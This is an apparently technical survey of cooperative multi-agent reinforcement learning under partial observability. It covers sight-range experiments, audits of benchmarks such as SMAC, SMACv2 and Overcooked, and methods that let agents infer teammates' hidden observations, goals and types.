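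The experiments cover the Multi-Robot Warehouse, Level-Based Foraging and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food on a grid, often by working together, and the return is the share of the food collected. In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent, and the score is the share of battles won. The table compares QMIX at a fixed range with QMIX using DSR, which could choose that range or shorter ones. Each result is an average over five training runs.

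| Task | Fixed range | DSR's candidates | QMIX, fixed range | QMIX with DSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, four agents and four items | 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.277 | 0.772 |
| Foraging, four agents and four items | 10 (whole map) | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.338 | 0.798 |
| Tiny warehouse, two robots | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5.85 | 11.90 |
| Tiny warehouse, two robots | 5 | 1 to 5 | 1.49 | 4.76 |
| SMAC, eight marines against nine | 9 | 3, 6, 9 | 0.452 | 0.508 |
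| SMAC, eight marines against nine | 21 | 3, 6, …, 21 | 0.120 | 0.472 |
| SMAC, three Stalkers and five Zealots a side | 21 | 3, 6, …, 21 | 0.784 | 0.736 |

The best range depended on the task and the stage of training. In a foraging task with two food items, a range of 2 was ahead after two million steps, but then levelled off while 4 and 6 overtook it. In that task, DSR usually began with short ranges and moved to longer ones. In the tiny warehouse, it tried longer ranges first and then settled on a range of one cell, which gives a 3 × 3 view. In the battle of eight marines against nine, it moved from 6 to 12 and beat fixed ranges of 3, 9, 15 and 21.

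However, DSR did slightly worse than the fixed range in several tasks, and both methods made few deliveries in a larger warehouse. The warehouse results also varied greatly between runs. With a fixed range of 5, DSR's average of 4.76 deliveries had a standard deviation of 4.70.

Other experiments found no dilemma. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (2023) tested QMIX on a SMAC map where an Overseer, a flying scout, and ten Banelings fight a single Roach. When the range rose from 5 to 10, the win rate rose from 39 to 63 per cent in the training setting and also improved in three other test settings. This is plausible because most of the difficulty in this task is finding the enemy. Zhao and colleagues trained agents with MAPPO, an actor-critic method, on two simpler tasks. In one, each agent observed its 2, 4, 6 or 8 nearest neighbours, and in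 the other it saw within a radius of 7, 10 or 14. In both tasks, the learning curves were similar across these settings.

Results conflict even on the same battle. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained QMIX on eight marines against nine and measured win rates of 95, 95 and 97 per cent at ranges of 5, 9 and 15. In the DSR experiments, QMIX won 45 per cent at a range of 9 and 23 per cent at 15. One possible cause is the input to the mixing network. SMAC normally supplies the complete state for training, but the DSR experiments replaced it with all the agents' observations joined together. A longer range therefore also gave the mixing network a larger and more repetitive input, which may have caused some of the drop in win rate, rather than the agents' own wider views.

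### Why extra input can hurt a learner

A planner can work out from its model that a distant robot is irrelevant, but a learner has to discover this from rewards, using limited experience. In a grid world, a sight range of one covers 9 cells, a range of three covers 49 and a range of five covers 121. If each cell is either free or occupied, there are 512 possible patterns in the 9-cell view and about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ in the 49-cell view. A neural network can learn without training on every pattern, but it must still learn which cells to ignore. Until it does, a chance correlation between a distant robot's position and a good result can affect the agent's choices.

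If limited experience is the cause, the disadvantage of a long sight range should shrink with training. This happened in the foraging task, where agents with ranges of 4 and 6 overtook those with a range of 2. But in the harder task with four food items, QMIX with a view of the whole map was still far behind after five million steps.

Shortening an agent's sight range removes irrelevant input only when that input is far away. *S2RL* (2022) points out that only some of the entities in an observation are useful, and their importance can change over time. Ideally, agents would learn to pick out the relevant entities themselves, but Liu, Jiang and Wang (2024) report in *Tacit Learning with Adaptive Information Selection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents struggle to judge which inputs matter for a cooperative task.

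Guan and colleagues therefore trained a network to do the selecting. It combines all agents' observations into one summary, and is trained so that a decoder can reconstruct the full state and predict later summaries from it. For each agent, a second network then multiplies each component of the summary by a weight between 0 and 1. The method did better than earlier communication methods on Traffic Junction, foraging and SMAC tasks, even though each agent had access to everyone's observations. This supports the view that extra information is harmful mainly when the learner cannot filter it.

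### When conditions change after training

A policy may also depend on the sight range at which it was trained. In the DSR experiments, a fixed schedule lengthened the sight range in steps, and performance dropped at each change even though the agents were receiving more information. *TACTIC* (Yu and Zaidi, 2025) likewise reports that existing communication methods often generalise poorly across sight ranges.

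Zhang and colleagues tested this with programs instead of trained networks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read SMAC's source code and wrote a control program for each battle. Every unit ran the program on its own observations, with a sight range of 9. The researchers then changed the range without changing the programs and got the following win rates.

| Battle | Range 5 | Range 9 (as written) | Range 15 |
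|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Eight marines against nine | 4% | 85% | 98% |
| Three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots | 6% | 100% | 100% |

The programs did no worse with a longer range, but two of the three failed with a shorter one. Range 5 gave enough information to win the marine battle, since QMIX trained at that range won 95 per cent of the time. The program failed because its rules relied on units it could no longer see. Codex then revised each program once for the new range without playing any battles. At range 5, this raised the win rate in the third battle from 6 to 34 per cent, but the marine program still failed. At range 15, the revised marine program won 71 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the original.

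Local views can also protect a controller from faults elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a robot arm mounted on a wheeled base, which had to bring the end of the arm to a target point. They trained three controllers in simulation: one agent with a full view controlling the whole robot, two agents with full views controlling the base and the arm, and two agents with the same split but only local information. With no faults, the single agent came closest to the targets and the local pair was nearly as good. When the researchers disabled the arm, the local pair came closest, while the pair with full views diverged in all three trials. When the researchers also changed the arm's starting position, the local pair again did best and the single agent failed to reach some targets. In a second simulator, with ten repetitions for each target, only the local pair succeeded consistently under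 both faults.

The base's local controller never received the arm's state, which is probably why unfamiliar values from the arm did not disturb it. The result for the two-agent controller with full views is harder to explain, because Zhao and colleagues proved that, with a shared reward and full observation, a single controller whose action probabilities factor across the parts of the robot has the same learning updates as a team of agents. They suggest that two networks that each process the whole state need more data to become robust.

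Their theoretical guarantee, which extends the result for fixed networks, adds little here because the base and the arm are immediate neighbours. A fault in one reaches the other after a single step, so the bound allows the loss of nearly all the reward. Zhao and colleagues also have no general method for choosing what each controller should observe.

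## Do the usual test environments require agents to cope with a limited view?

An environment can hide most of its state from an agent without making the task harder. The hidden part may have no effect on the reward. For example, robot 1 gains nothing from knowing where a robot at the far end of the warehouse is. The agent may also be able to infer the hidden part. If robot 2 always leaves its station at the same time, robot 1 can tell from a clock whether it has left. Finally, the hidden part may be something no agent can ever observe, in which case no policy can use it.

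In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something relevant to another agent's current or future choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observation. At the junction, this happens when robot 2 has seen that the side aisle is full and robot 1 has not. When no agent has such information, each can either ignore what it does not see or infer it without help from its teammates.

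### Winning battles without looking

Ellis and colleagues examined SMAC, the set of StarCraft battles that many of the sight range experiments used. If a task always starts in the same state and nothing in it is random, the agents can play optimally by each following a fixed list of actions. They therefore trained "open-loop" policies that received only the agent's number and the time step, and compared them with policies that also received SMAC's usual observations.

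With MAPPO, the open-loop policies did as well as policies with observations on several maps, including the battle with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. With eight marines against nine, they did much worse but still won often. The open-loop approach learned a good policy with MAPPO, QMIX or both on all but four of SMAC's 14 maps.

In another test, Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the state and observations and trained a network to predict QMIX's team value from the time step alone. The average error was below 12 per cent of the mean value on every map they tested except five marines against six.

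SMAC's distances partly explain why a policy with no view can win as often as one with the normal view. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that, by default, a unit can see to a distance of 9 and shoot to a distance of 6, so it can see an enemy before the enemy is in range. The two sides also start close together, so they are easy to find. Where the two policies win equally often, a lower win rate at some setting in the sight range experiments probably reflects difficulty in learning, not a lack of necessary information.

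SMACv2 draws each team's unit types at random before every battle and varies the starting positions, placing the allies either opposite a mirror image of themselves or in the centre with enemies around them. It also gives each unit type its own sight and attack range, with a minimum attack range of 2. Training open-loop policies, which don't use observations of the battle, failed to produce a good policy on any of its maps.

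Random starts force agents to use what they see, but not to depend on what their teammates have seen. Ellis and colleagues added an extended partial observability challenge to make agents rely on each other's observations. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each other agent gets one random draw, with probability p of success, and an agent that fails cannot see that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range. The challenge also removes the list of attacks available to each agent, since it would reveal hidden enemies. With six units against five, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps at p = 1 but struggled at p = 0, so the hidden information clearly mattered. Results at p = 0.5 were similar to those at p = 0.

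### Agreements that replace information

Agents can also avoid needing information by settling on a convention, as the tiger agents did when they stopped listening and opened an agreed door. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small game to study this. Each of four agents observes its two neighbours' previous actions, chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions.

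Reactive agents scored 9.59 and recurrent agents 9.97. "Blind" agents, which received no observations, scored 9.23 with a reactive network and 8.94 with a recurrent one. They didn't need to observe anyone because they had learned to stick to predictable actions. Replacing two of the four agents with ones that cycled through actions on a fixed schedule lowered all the scores to between 4 and 5.

They then trained new agents alongside the cycling partners, which started each episode at a random point in their cycles. This time the recurrent agents learned to predict their partners, the reactive agents did worse and the blind agents failed, which showed that the same networks could use history when the task had no shortcut.

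### How the 2026 audit works

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, a paper from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, applied this question to 37 scenarios in common use:

- Multi-Particle Environments (MPE): three tasks in which simple agents move and sometimes send messages on a plane.
- SMAX: nine battles copied from SMAC and three in the style of SMACv2. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, created SMAX as a fast approximation of SMAC that does not need the StarCraft program.
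- Overcooked: five kitchens from the original version and 11 from OvercookedV2, in which cooks prepare and deliver dishes.
- Hanabi: the two-player version of a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other clues.
- MaBrax: five simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents.

They trained agents with IPPO and MAPPO, two versions of proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can change a policy. IPPO gives each agent its own critic, and MAPPO uses a centralised one. They trained both reactive and recurrent policies with each algorithm, using ten runs per setting and no parameter sharing. For the original Overcooked, they needed only IPPO because its agents already see everything.

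The main test compares returns. For two runs with the same task, algorithm and random seed, the memory–reactive gap is

Δ = J(recurrent) − J(reactive),

where J is the mean return of the trained policy. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the gaps by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. For example, if memory made no difference, all of ten gaps would be positive with probability 1/1,024. Tessera and colleagues required a probability below 0.05.

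Other measures use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z), where H is entropy, or uncertainty. This is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. Suppose robot 1 sees an empty corridor. Half of the time it waits because it saw robot 2 a step earlier, and otherwise it moves forward. For an observer who knows only the current view, the robot's next action has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. The previous observation removes that uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information about the action.

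In the formulas below, oᵢ and aᵢ are agent i's current observation and action, τᵢ is everything it observed and did up to the previous step, and hᵢ = (τᵢ, oᵢ) is its full history.

- History–action relevance, I(τᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ), is how much an agent's past reveals about its action beyond what its current observation reveals. A companion measure, I(oᵢ; aᵢ), is how much the current observation reveals.
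- Private information flow, I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ), is how much agent i's history helps to predict agent j's action once j's own history is known.
- Action–action coupling, I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ), is how far two agents' actions at the same step go together beyond what their observations explain.
- Directed action information, (1/T) Σₜ I(τᵢ; aⱼ | τⱼ), is how much agent i's past helps to predict agent j's next action, averaged over the T steps of an episode.

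Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the most uncertainty it could remove, which gives a number between 0 and 1. They replace the complete past with a recurrent network's memory or a short window of recent steps. Estimates from limited data can be positive even when there is no connection, so they also shuffle each agent's actions within each episode and recalculate the measures. A scenario counts as having a property if at least one agent scores above the shuffled average under at least one training set-up. For memory, they require both a significant gap in returns and history–action relevance above the shuffled average.

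### What the audit found

| Suite | Memory raises returns | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 style | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
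| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 (43%) | 26 of 37 (70%) | 24 of 37 (65%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |

Memory raised returns in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, even though history–action relevance was above the shuffled average in all of them. MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria, so it is the only one in the audit that consistently tests both hidden information and coordination.

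The three MPE tasks hide different information from agents. In Speaker–Listener, a stationary speaker knows the goal and can send only a narrow message to the listener that must reach it. The memory gap was 14.84, and directed influence was the highest of the three tasks. In Simple Reference, each of two agents sees the other's goal, and they share a wider message channel. The memory gap was 6.50, although history–action relevance was the lowest. In Simple Spread, agents must cover different landmarks without messages. The memory gap was 2.50, and history–action relevance and private information flow were both the highest. The gaps are not comparable across tasks because the tasks are scored differently.

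In the original Overcooked, every agent sees the whole kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) limited each cook's view to a radius in *OvercookedV2*, but judged that this alone would not make the hidden part matter, so they also had the game choose recipes at random and show the current one only to cooks near an indicator. In the Demo Cook Simple layout, one agent sees the recipe and the other must infer it from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot (*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026). Private information flow appeared in one of the five original kitchens and in nine of the 11 new ones.

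Gessler and colleagues' own results also support this. They paired agents from separate training runs and compared their scores with those of agents trained together. In the original Forced Coordination kitchen, the difference was 61 points. It shrank to 8 when agents trained from a wider range of starting states, so most of it came from unfamiliar situations. With the same wider training, the difference stayed above 130 points in five of OvercookedV2's six new coordination layouts.

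Yet memory did not reliably help in any OvercookedV2 kitchen, and recurrent policies had a lower median return than policies without memory in nine of the 11. One possible reason is that agents can store information in the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues saw agents trained together place an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, and a cook that can see the counter doesn't need to remember the signal.

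Tessera and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the current joint angles and speeds in MaBrax may be enough to choose a good movement. In Hanabi, the recurrent players scored only 0.28 points more than the reactive ones, out of a maximum of 25. The players could see the whole discard pile, and a version that showed only its top card might require memory.

### How far to trust the measures

A gain from memory does not prove that agents inferred something hidden. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained single agents on simulated robots and often found that a recurrent agent with some of the state hidden beat a reactive agent that received all of it. Recovering the hidden information cannot explain this advantage, because the reactive agent already had it. Memory can also help agents keep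 track of time, which could explain part of the gains on SMAX's versions of the SMAC maps. Units start in fixed positions on these maps, and Ellis and colleagues' policies that relied only on elapsed time had done well on the originals.

The information measures are weaker evidence than the returns. A reactive policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its history–action relevance should be zero. In the original Overcooked kitchens, however, the estimates for reactive policies ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, and in four of the five kitchens they were higher than those for recurrent policies. The estimator probably misses some of the information in a large observation, and some of what it misses is then counted as coming from the past. Shuffling the actions does not correct this error, because it also breaks the link between actions and current observations.

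Private information flow has the same problem. When agents act on their own histories and randomise independently, hⱼ already contains everything that affects agent j's choice, so the true value of I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ) is zero. A positive estimate means only that something j responds to is easier to extract from i's history than from j's. The rise between the two versions of Overcooked is consistent with what the designers changed, but it does not measure how much the agents needed each other's information. Directed influence avoids this problem because it does not condition on j's current observation, which i's earlier actions may have changed.

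Estimates can also differ greatly between studies. For IPPO agents in two-player Hanabi, Tessera and colleagues reported in 2025 that current observations accounted for 69 per cent of the maximum possible information about actions. In the 2026 audit, the share was about 10 per cent, even though the audit divided by a smaller quantity, which should, if anything, make the share larger.

All the results describe the policies that two related algorithms learned, not what the tasks require of the best possible team. Tessera and colleagues say that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results. For instance, the small gap in Hanabi may mean that IPPO and MAPPO failed to learn to use memory. The audit also found private information flow in two-thirds of each kind of SMAX battle, and its authors suggest that the SMACv2 redesign may not have increased it. But Rutherford and colleagues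 describe the SMACv2-style maps as having random units and starting positions, and don't mention the enemy masking that Ellis and colleagues added to make hidden information matter.

When a new method scores higher on one of these benchmarks, a reader should ask whether the task needed the hidden information. If an agent that receives only a clock, or nothing at all, scores as well, the gain is weak evidence that the method copes better with a limited view. Tao and colleagues recommend also training agents that receive more of the state, with the same algorithm and network size. In the game of Battleship, they compare an agent that learns only whether its last shot hit, one that sees a record of all its past shots, and one that also sees the ships. Better memory should improve the first agent's score by at most the gap between it and the second. If there is no gap, the hidden information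 may be irrelevant, or the extra input may have made learning harder, as a longer sight range sometimes does.

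## How can an agent learn to predict others it cannot fully see?

If a task depends on hidden information that no other agent sends, an agent has to infer it from its own history. Agent modelling means learning to infer another agent's actions, observations, goals or policy. At the junction, robot 1 could try to infer whether robot 2 will turn into the side aisle, whether it has seen that the aisle is full, which station it is driving to, or whether it tends to give way.

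*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys research on this problem going back to the beginnings of game theory. The simplest method it covers is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Some later methods make the counts depend on the situation. Others fit a small automaton or a neural network to the other agent's choices, or infer its goals and plans from its actions.

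Most of these methods need a record of what the other agent did. Albrecht and Stone assumed that the modelling agent has some way to identify the others' actions, and listed reconstructing a policy under partial observability as an open problem. In robot football, for example, a player has to infer a pass from changes in the ball's position and speed. A 2009 method in the survey used recorded matches to train one classifier to infer a player's action from two successive states of the field and another to predict the player's next action.

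### What a local history can reveal

The four targets differ in what robot 1 must observe to predict them.

| Target | Example at the junction | When robot 1's history can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | robot 2 drives on or turns | robot 2, or an effect of its move, is in view |
| Observation | robot 2 sees that the side aisle is full | the two views overlap, robot 2 sends a message, or its behaviour depends on what it sees |
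| Goal | the station robot 2 is driving to | robot 1 has watched robot 2 past the point where the routes divide |
| Type | robot 2 gives way or never does | robot 1 has watched situations in which the types behave differently |

A type is a complete policy from a list the designers drew up in advance. Goals and types usually stay the same throughout an episode, so an agent can accumulate evidence about them. Old evidence about another agent's actions and observations loses value once that agent is out of view, because these change at every step.

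For any target x, the best possible prediction from robot 1's history h₁ is the distribution P(x | h₁). If x is independent of h₁, this equals P(x), the distribution of x averaged over all situations, and neither more data nor a larger network can improve on it.

The training objective also affects the prediction. A network that minimises squared error converges towards the average of the possible values. If robot 2 is equally likely to be in cell 4 or cell 10, the network predicts cell 7, where robot 2 cannot be. A network trained to assign a probability to each cell can instead give cells 4 and 10 a probability of one half each.

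Learning P(x | h₁) requires examples that pair histories with true values of x. Centralised training with decentralised execution can supply them.

### Reconstructing what another agent sees and does

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called LIAM, short for Local Information Agent Modelling. It trains one agent to act alongside others whose policies are fixed. At the start of each episode, the environment draws the others' policy at random from a set, and the learning agent never receives its label. LIAM works as follows:

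1. A recurrent network, the encoder, receives the agent's own observations and past actions and outputs a vector zₜ, the embedding.
2. A second network, the decoder, receives only zₜ. It outputs a reconstruction of the others' current observations and a probability for each of their possible actions.
3. Training compares both outputs with the truth and adjusts the two networks.
4. The policy receives the agent's current observation together with zₜ. Reinforcement learning trains the policy at the same time, but the reward signal does not change the encoder.
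5. After training, the decoder is no longer needed. The agent runs only the encoder and the policy, so it needs only its own history.

The loss for the encoder and decoder over an episode of H steps is

L = (1/H) Σₜ [ (f_o(zₜ) − o′ₜ)² − log f_a(a′ₜ | zₜ) ],

where o′ₜ and a′ₜ are the others' true observation and action, and f_o and f_a are the decoder's two outputs. The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed observation. The second is small if the decoder gave the true action a high probability: a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Since the decoder receives nothing but zₜ, the encoder can lower the loss only by packing useful information about the others into it.

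Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three environments, with ten fixed policies for the other agents in each:

- In double speaker–listener, two agents must each reach the landmark that matches their own colour. Each sees the other's colour but not its own, and they exchange short messages in codes that vary between partners.
- In level-based foraging, the agent collects food on a 20 × 20 grid and sees four cells in each direction. Its partner sees the whole grid.
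- In predator–prey, the agent is the prey and has a limited view, while the three predators see everything.

The experiments compared LIAM with an agent whose encoder received the others' true observations and actions even during execution, and with a recurrent agent that had no explicit model of the others. In all three environments, LIAM's average return over five runs was closer to the fully informed agent's than to the recurrent agent's. LIAM also beat three other ways of learning an embedding, including one that learned to predict the agent's own next observation and reward and one that learned to identify the partner's policy.

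One episode of double speaker–listener shows how the inference proceeds. The agent's colour is red, and the decoder estimates this colour as part of reconstructing the partner's observation. At the start, the estimates for red, green and blue are all close to 0.3, as expected when a decoder is trained with squared error and the three colours are equally likely. By step 7 the estimate favours blue, and the agent heads for the blue landmark. After ten exchanges of messages the estimate favours red, and the agent turns round. Across episodes, the reconstructed colour and the predicted partner action were each right more than 90 per cent of the time after ten steps.

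The agent gets this information partly by sending messages and observing how the partner reacts. Each of the ten partners combined one message code with one way of responding to messages, so a partner's reactions probably helped the agent identify its code. In the other two environments, LIAM predicted actions less accurately because the other agents were often out of view.

Papoudakis and colleagues also tested LIAM with parts removed on the double speaker–listener task. Returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only the partner's observations or only its actions, and when the encoder received only the agent's own observations or only its own actions. They fell furthest when the decoder reconstructed the agent's own next observation and action instead of the partner's. In this task, a good summary of the agent's own experience therefore could not replace training on the partner's.

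LIAM's agent never receives its partner's observations. In *Centralized training with hybrid execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), Santos, Carvalho and colleagues studied teams whose members share their observations over an unreliable channel. At each step, agent i receives agent j's observation with probability p. The agents do not know p in advance, and it can take any value from 0 to 1.

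The MARO method trains every agent's policy or value network as if all observations always arrived, and trains a recurrent network to predict how the whole set of observations will change in the next step. In use, each agent runs its own copy of the recurrent network. The agent uses the observations that arrive and replaces missing ones with predicted values, which also feed into the next prediction. All agents receive every observation at the first step, so much of what the network does is remember a known starting point and extrapolate from it.

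Santos and colleagues tested MARO on six tasks with four learning algorithms, drawing p at random for each episode. MARO matched or outperformed every alternative in 22 of the 24 combinations. The differences were largest in a task with two teams of two agents, where one member of each team observes only horizontal positions and speeds and the other only vertical ones. With MAPPO, the average return was −827 for MARO, −1,117 for agents that used only their own observations, and −1,112 for agents that had trained with random gaps and received zeros in place of missing observations.

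The two exceptions were foraging tasks, in which MARO fell behind agents that had trained with missing observations. When few observations arrived, its policies had to act on predictions alone, which they had never done in training. When Santos and colleagues also dropped observations at random during MARO's training, it caught up. The change did not help in every task, so they recommend treating it as a setting to tune.

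Four of the six tasks were new. Santos and colleagues left out some standard tasks because sharing observations did not help in them, even when every message arrived. This is consistent with the benchmark audit in the previous section.

### Using predictions to shape an agent's memory

A recurrent agent that learns only from rewards may discard information about its teammates if that information rarely affects the reward. BEPAL, short for Belief-based Predictive Auxiliary Learning, adds a prediction task to prevent this. In the version by Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent has a memory hₜ that it updates from its observations and from messages, and it decides at each step whether to broadcast hₜ to its teammates. A decoder predicts every agent's motion and future reward from hₜ, and the total loss is

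L = L_RL + λ L_aux,

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_aux is the squared error of the predictions and λ sets their weight. Both terms adjust the network that produces hₜ, whereas in LIAM only the prediction loss does. The policy never receives the predictions themselves. As in LIAM, the agents do not need the decoder after training.

Huang and colleagues removed the predictions one at a time in two environments to find out which ones mattered. In the first, five agents search for a stationary prey on a 12 × 12 grid with ten obstacles, and an episode lasts at most 40 steps. In the second, a football simulator, three attackers with a limited view try to score against one defender and a goalkeeper.

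| Training | Steps to finish the search | Football success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and reward prediction | 22.21 | 83.64% |
| Motion prediction only | 24.52 | 72.97% |
| Reward prediction only | 36.86 | 19.14% |
| Neither | 39.37 | 8.35% |

Motion prediction therefore accounted for most of the gain. Huang and colleagues suggest that reward prediction adds less because the critic already learns something similar. The predictions lengthened each training epoch by about 8 per cent.

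A 2026 paper with the same title, by Huang, Khan and colleagues, compared BEPAL with two communication methods that learn only from rewards. With a moving prey, agents that broadcast to everyone took 20.9 steps with BEPAL and 38.9 with TarMAC, a method that weights incoming messages by relevance. Agents that passed messages along a graph of connections took 24.3 steps with BEPAL and 32.2 with MAGIC, a method built for such graphs. BEPAL's gain was larger with broadcasting in all seven test settings. Huang and colleagues think this is because messages limit how accurate an agent's predictions can become, and information from distant teammates arrives late when other agents have to relay it.

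One episode shows the effect of messages. At step 3, no agent has seen the prey, and predator 2's decoded estimate wrongly places it in an unexplored part of the map. By step 5, predator 1 has seen the prey and broadcast its memory. Predator 2's estimate then moves towards the prey's true position, although predator 2 still cannot see the prey.

The 2026 paper also reports that lower prediction error correlated with better performance in traffic and football tasks, with rank correlations between −0.54 and −0.94. This is weaker evidence than the ablation, because prediction and performance can both improve during training without one causing the other.

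Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Think How Your Teammates Think*, did without messages. Their method, AIM, borrows its structure from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent perceives its surroundings, forms beliefs and then acts. Every agent builds three "portraits" of each teammate:

- **Perception.** The agent takes its own observation, recalculates positions with the teammate at the centre and keeps only what both can see. A recurrent network summarises the sequence of these reconstructed views.
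- **Belief.** From its own history and the teammate's index, the agent computes a probability distribution over a hidden vector z and draws a sample from it.
- **Action.** A network predicts the teammate's action from the perception summary and z. Training compares this prediction with the true action.

Training the belief also minimises the difference between two distributions over z, one computed without the teammate's action and one with it. This difference would also be zero if neither distribution depended on the action, so the action prediction has to keep z informative. Another loss term discourages abrupt changes in z between steps.

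An agent gives each of its portraits an accuracy score, keeps the k highest-scoring ones and weights their beliefs by relevance before estimating the value of its own actions. The loss does not compare the accuracy score with the portrait's actual error. Training only rewards a high score for the agent's true view of itself and similar scores for two agents' portraits of each other. Beyond that, Wu and colleagues rely on similar inputs receiving similar scores. Performance fell when k was too large, much as it can when a longer sight range adds irrelevant input.

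AIM trains all the agents together with QMIX. Wu and colleagues compared AIM with QMIX alone and with a variant that computed beliefs from the teammate's reconstructed view.

| SMAC battle | QMIX | Belief from the teammate's reconstructed view | Belief from the agent's own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight marines against nine | 87.2% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| Three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots | 0% | 50.4% | 58.7% |
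| Six Hydralisks against eight Zealots | 0% | 53.6% | 67.6% |

Information theory gives a reason why the agent's own history worked better. The reconstructed view is computed from the agent's own observations, so it cannot contain any information about the teammate that those observations lack, and it leaves out everything beyond the overlap. Policies that receive only the current timestep can do well on many SMAC battles, so AIM's results on SMACv2, where it matched or beat two methods that let agents communicate, are better evidence that it infers something from observations.

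### Inferring the team from an outsider's reactions

Teammates who watch different things may make conflicting predictions, even if each prediction is reasonable. Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief*, addressed this problem for teams that cannot communicate and whose members can each observe only one other actor at a time. All the agents watch the same outsider, a "witness" whose behaviour responds to the team, such as a prey that the team is herding towards a goal.

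They first trained a policy that receives the full state, with guidance from a hand-written controller that commands the whole team. They ran this policy for several thousand episodes and trained a second network, the belief network, to estimate the teammates' positions. Its inputs are the recent positions of the witness, the goal and its own previous estimate. In use, every agent runs a copy of both networks. Since the copies are identical and receive similar inputs, their estimates stay close.

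The belief network's loss reflects what the witness can reveal. Swapping two herders of the same kind does not change how the prey moves, so no network could work out from its movements which herder is which. Training therefore pairs the estimated positions with the true ones in whatever order gives the smallest error:

L = min_σ Σⱼ ‖b(j) − y(σ(j))‖²,

where b(j) is an estimated position, y a true one and σ an ordering of the teammates.

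The comparison method let each agent choose whom to watch, usually the actor whose position it was least certain about. The agent tracked everyone else by running models of their behaviour. The table shows the share of 1,000 episodes in which the team succeeded.

| Task | All watch the witness | Each chooses whom to watch | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding a prey | 92.0% | 13.3% | 100.0% |
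| Keeping a football from a defender | 36.8% | 0.0% | 67.3% |
| Drones shielding targets from an intruder | 74.7% | 9.8% | 99.1% |
| Drones containing a fire | 71.0% | 49.3% | 98.6% |
| Producers sharing a scarce resource | 97.5% | 38.3% | 97.5% |

The choice of what to watch may not explain all of the difference. The belief network trained on data from the learned policy that the teammates followed, while the comparison method modelled them with the hand-written controller.

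Both methods were poor at estimating how individual teammates differed. Watching the witness gave a better estimate of the team's centre. The prey's movement rule may explain why. The prey sums the pushes away from every herder, so two herders at equal distances on opposite sides cancel out, whether they are two metres away or three. The team's centre is the same in both cases, but its spread differs.

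Mehlman and colleagues used this result to handle larger teams. For 40 herders, the network estimated only the centre, direction and elongation of an ellipse around the group. For 60 producers, it estimated the average stockpile and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Both success rates were almost the same as with the full state. The approach requires a witness that responds to the whole team. In the football task, the defender reacts mainly to the ball, which may explain the low success rate.

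### Recognising a known team

An agent that joins an existing team without time to practise can try to recognise the team's type. If it has a full model of each known combination of team and task, it can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one after every observation. An earlier method did this with tables, and its largest test environment had about 4,800 states.

RecBayes, by Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, replaces the tables with a recurrent classifier. The agent first plays with each known team, learns a good policy πₖ for each combination k and records its own observations and actions. The classifier then learns to name the combination from these records. In use, the agent mixes its policies according to the classifier's probabilities:

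π(a | h) = Σₖ p(k | h) πₖ(a | h).

Unlike the other methods, RecBayes does not need the true state or the teammates' observations and actions, even during training. But it needs labelled experience with every team and a separate policy for each combination.

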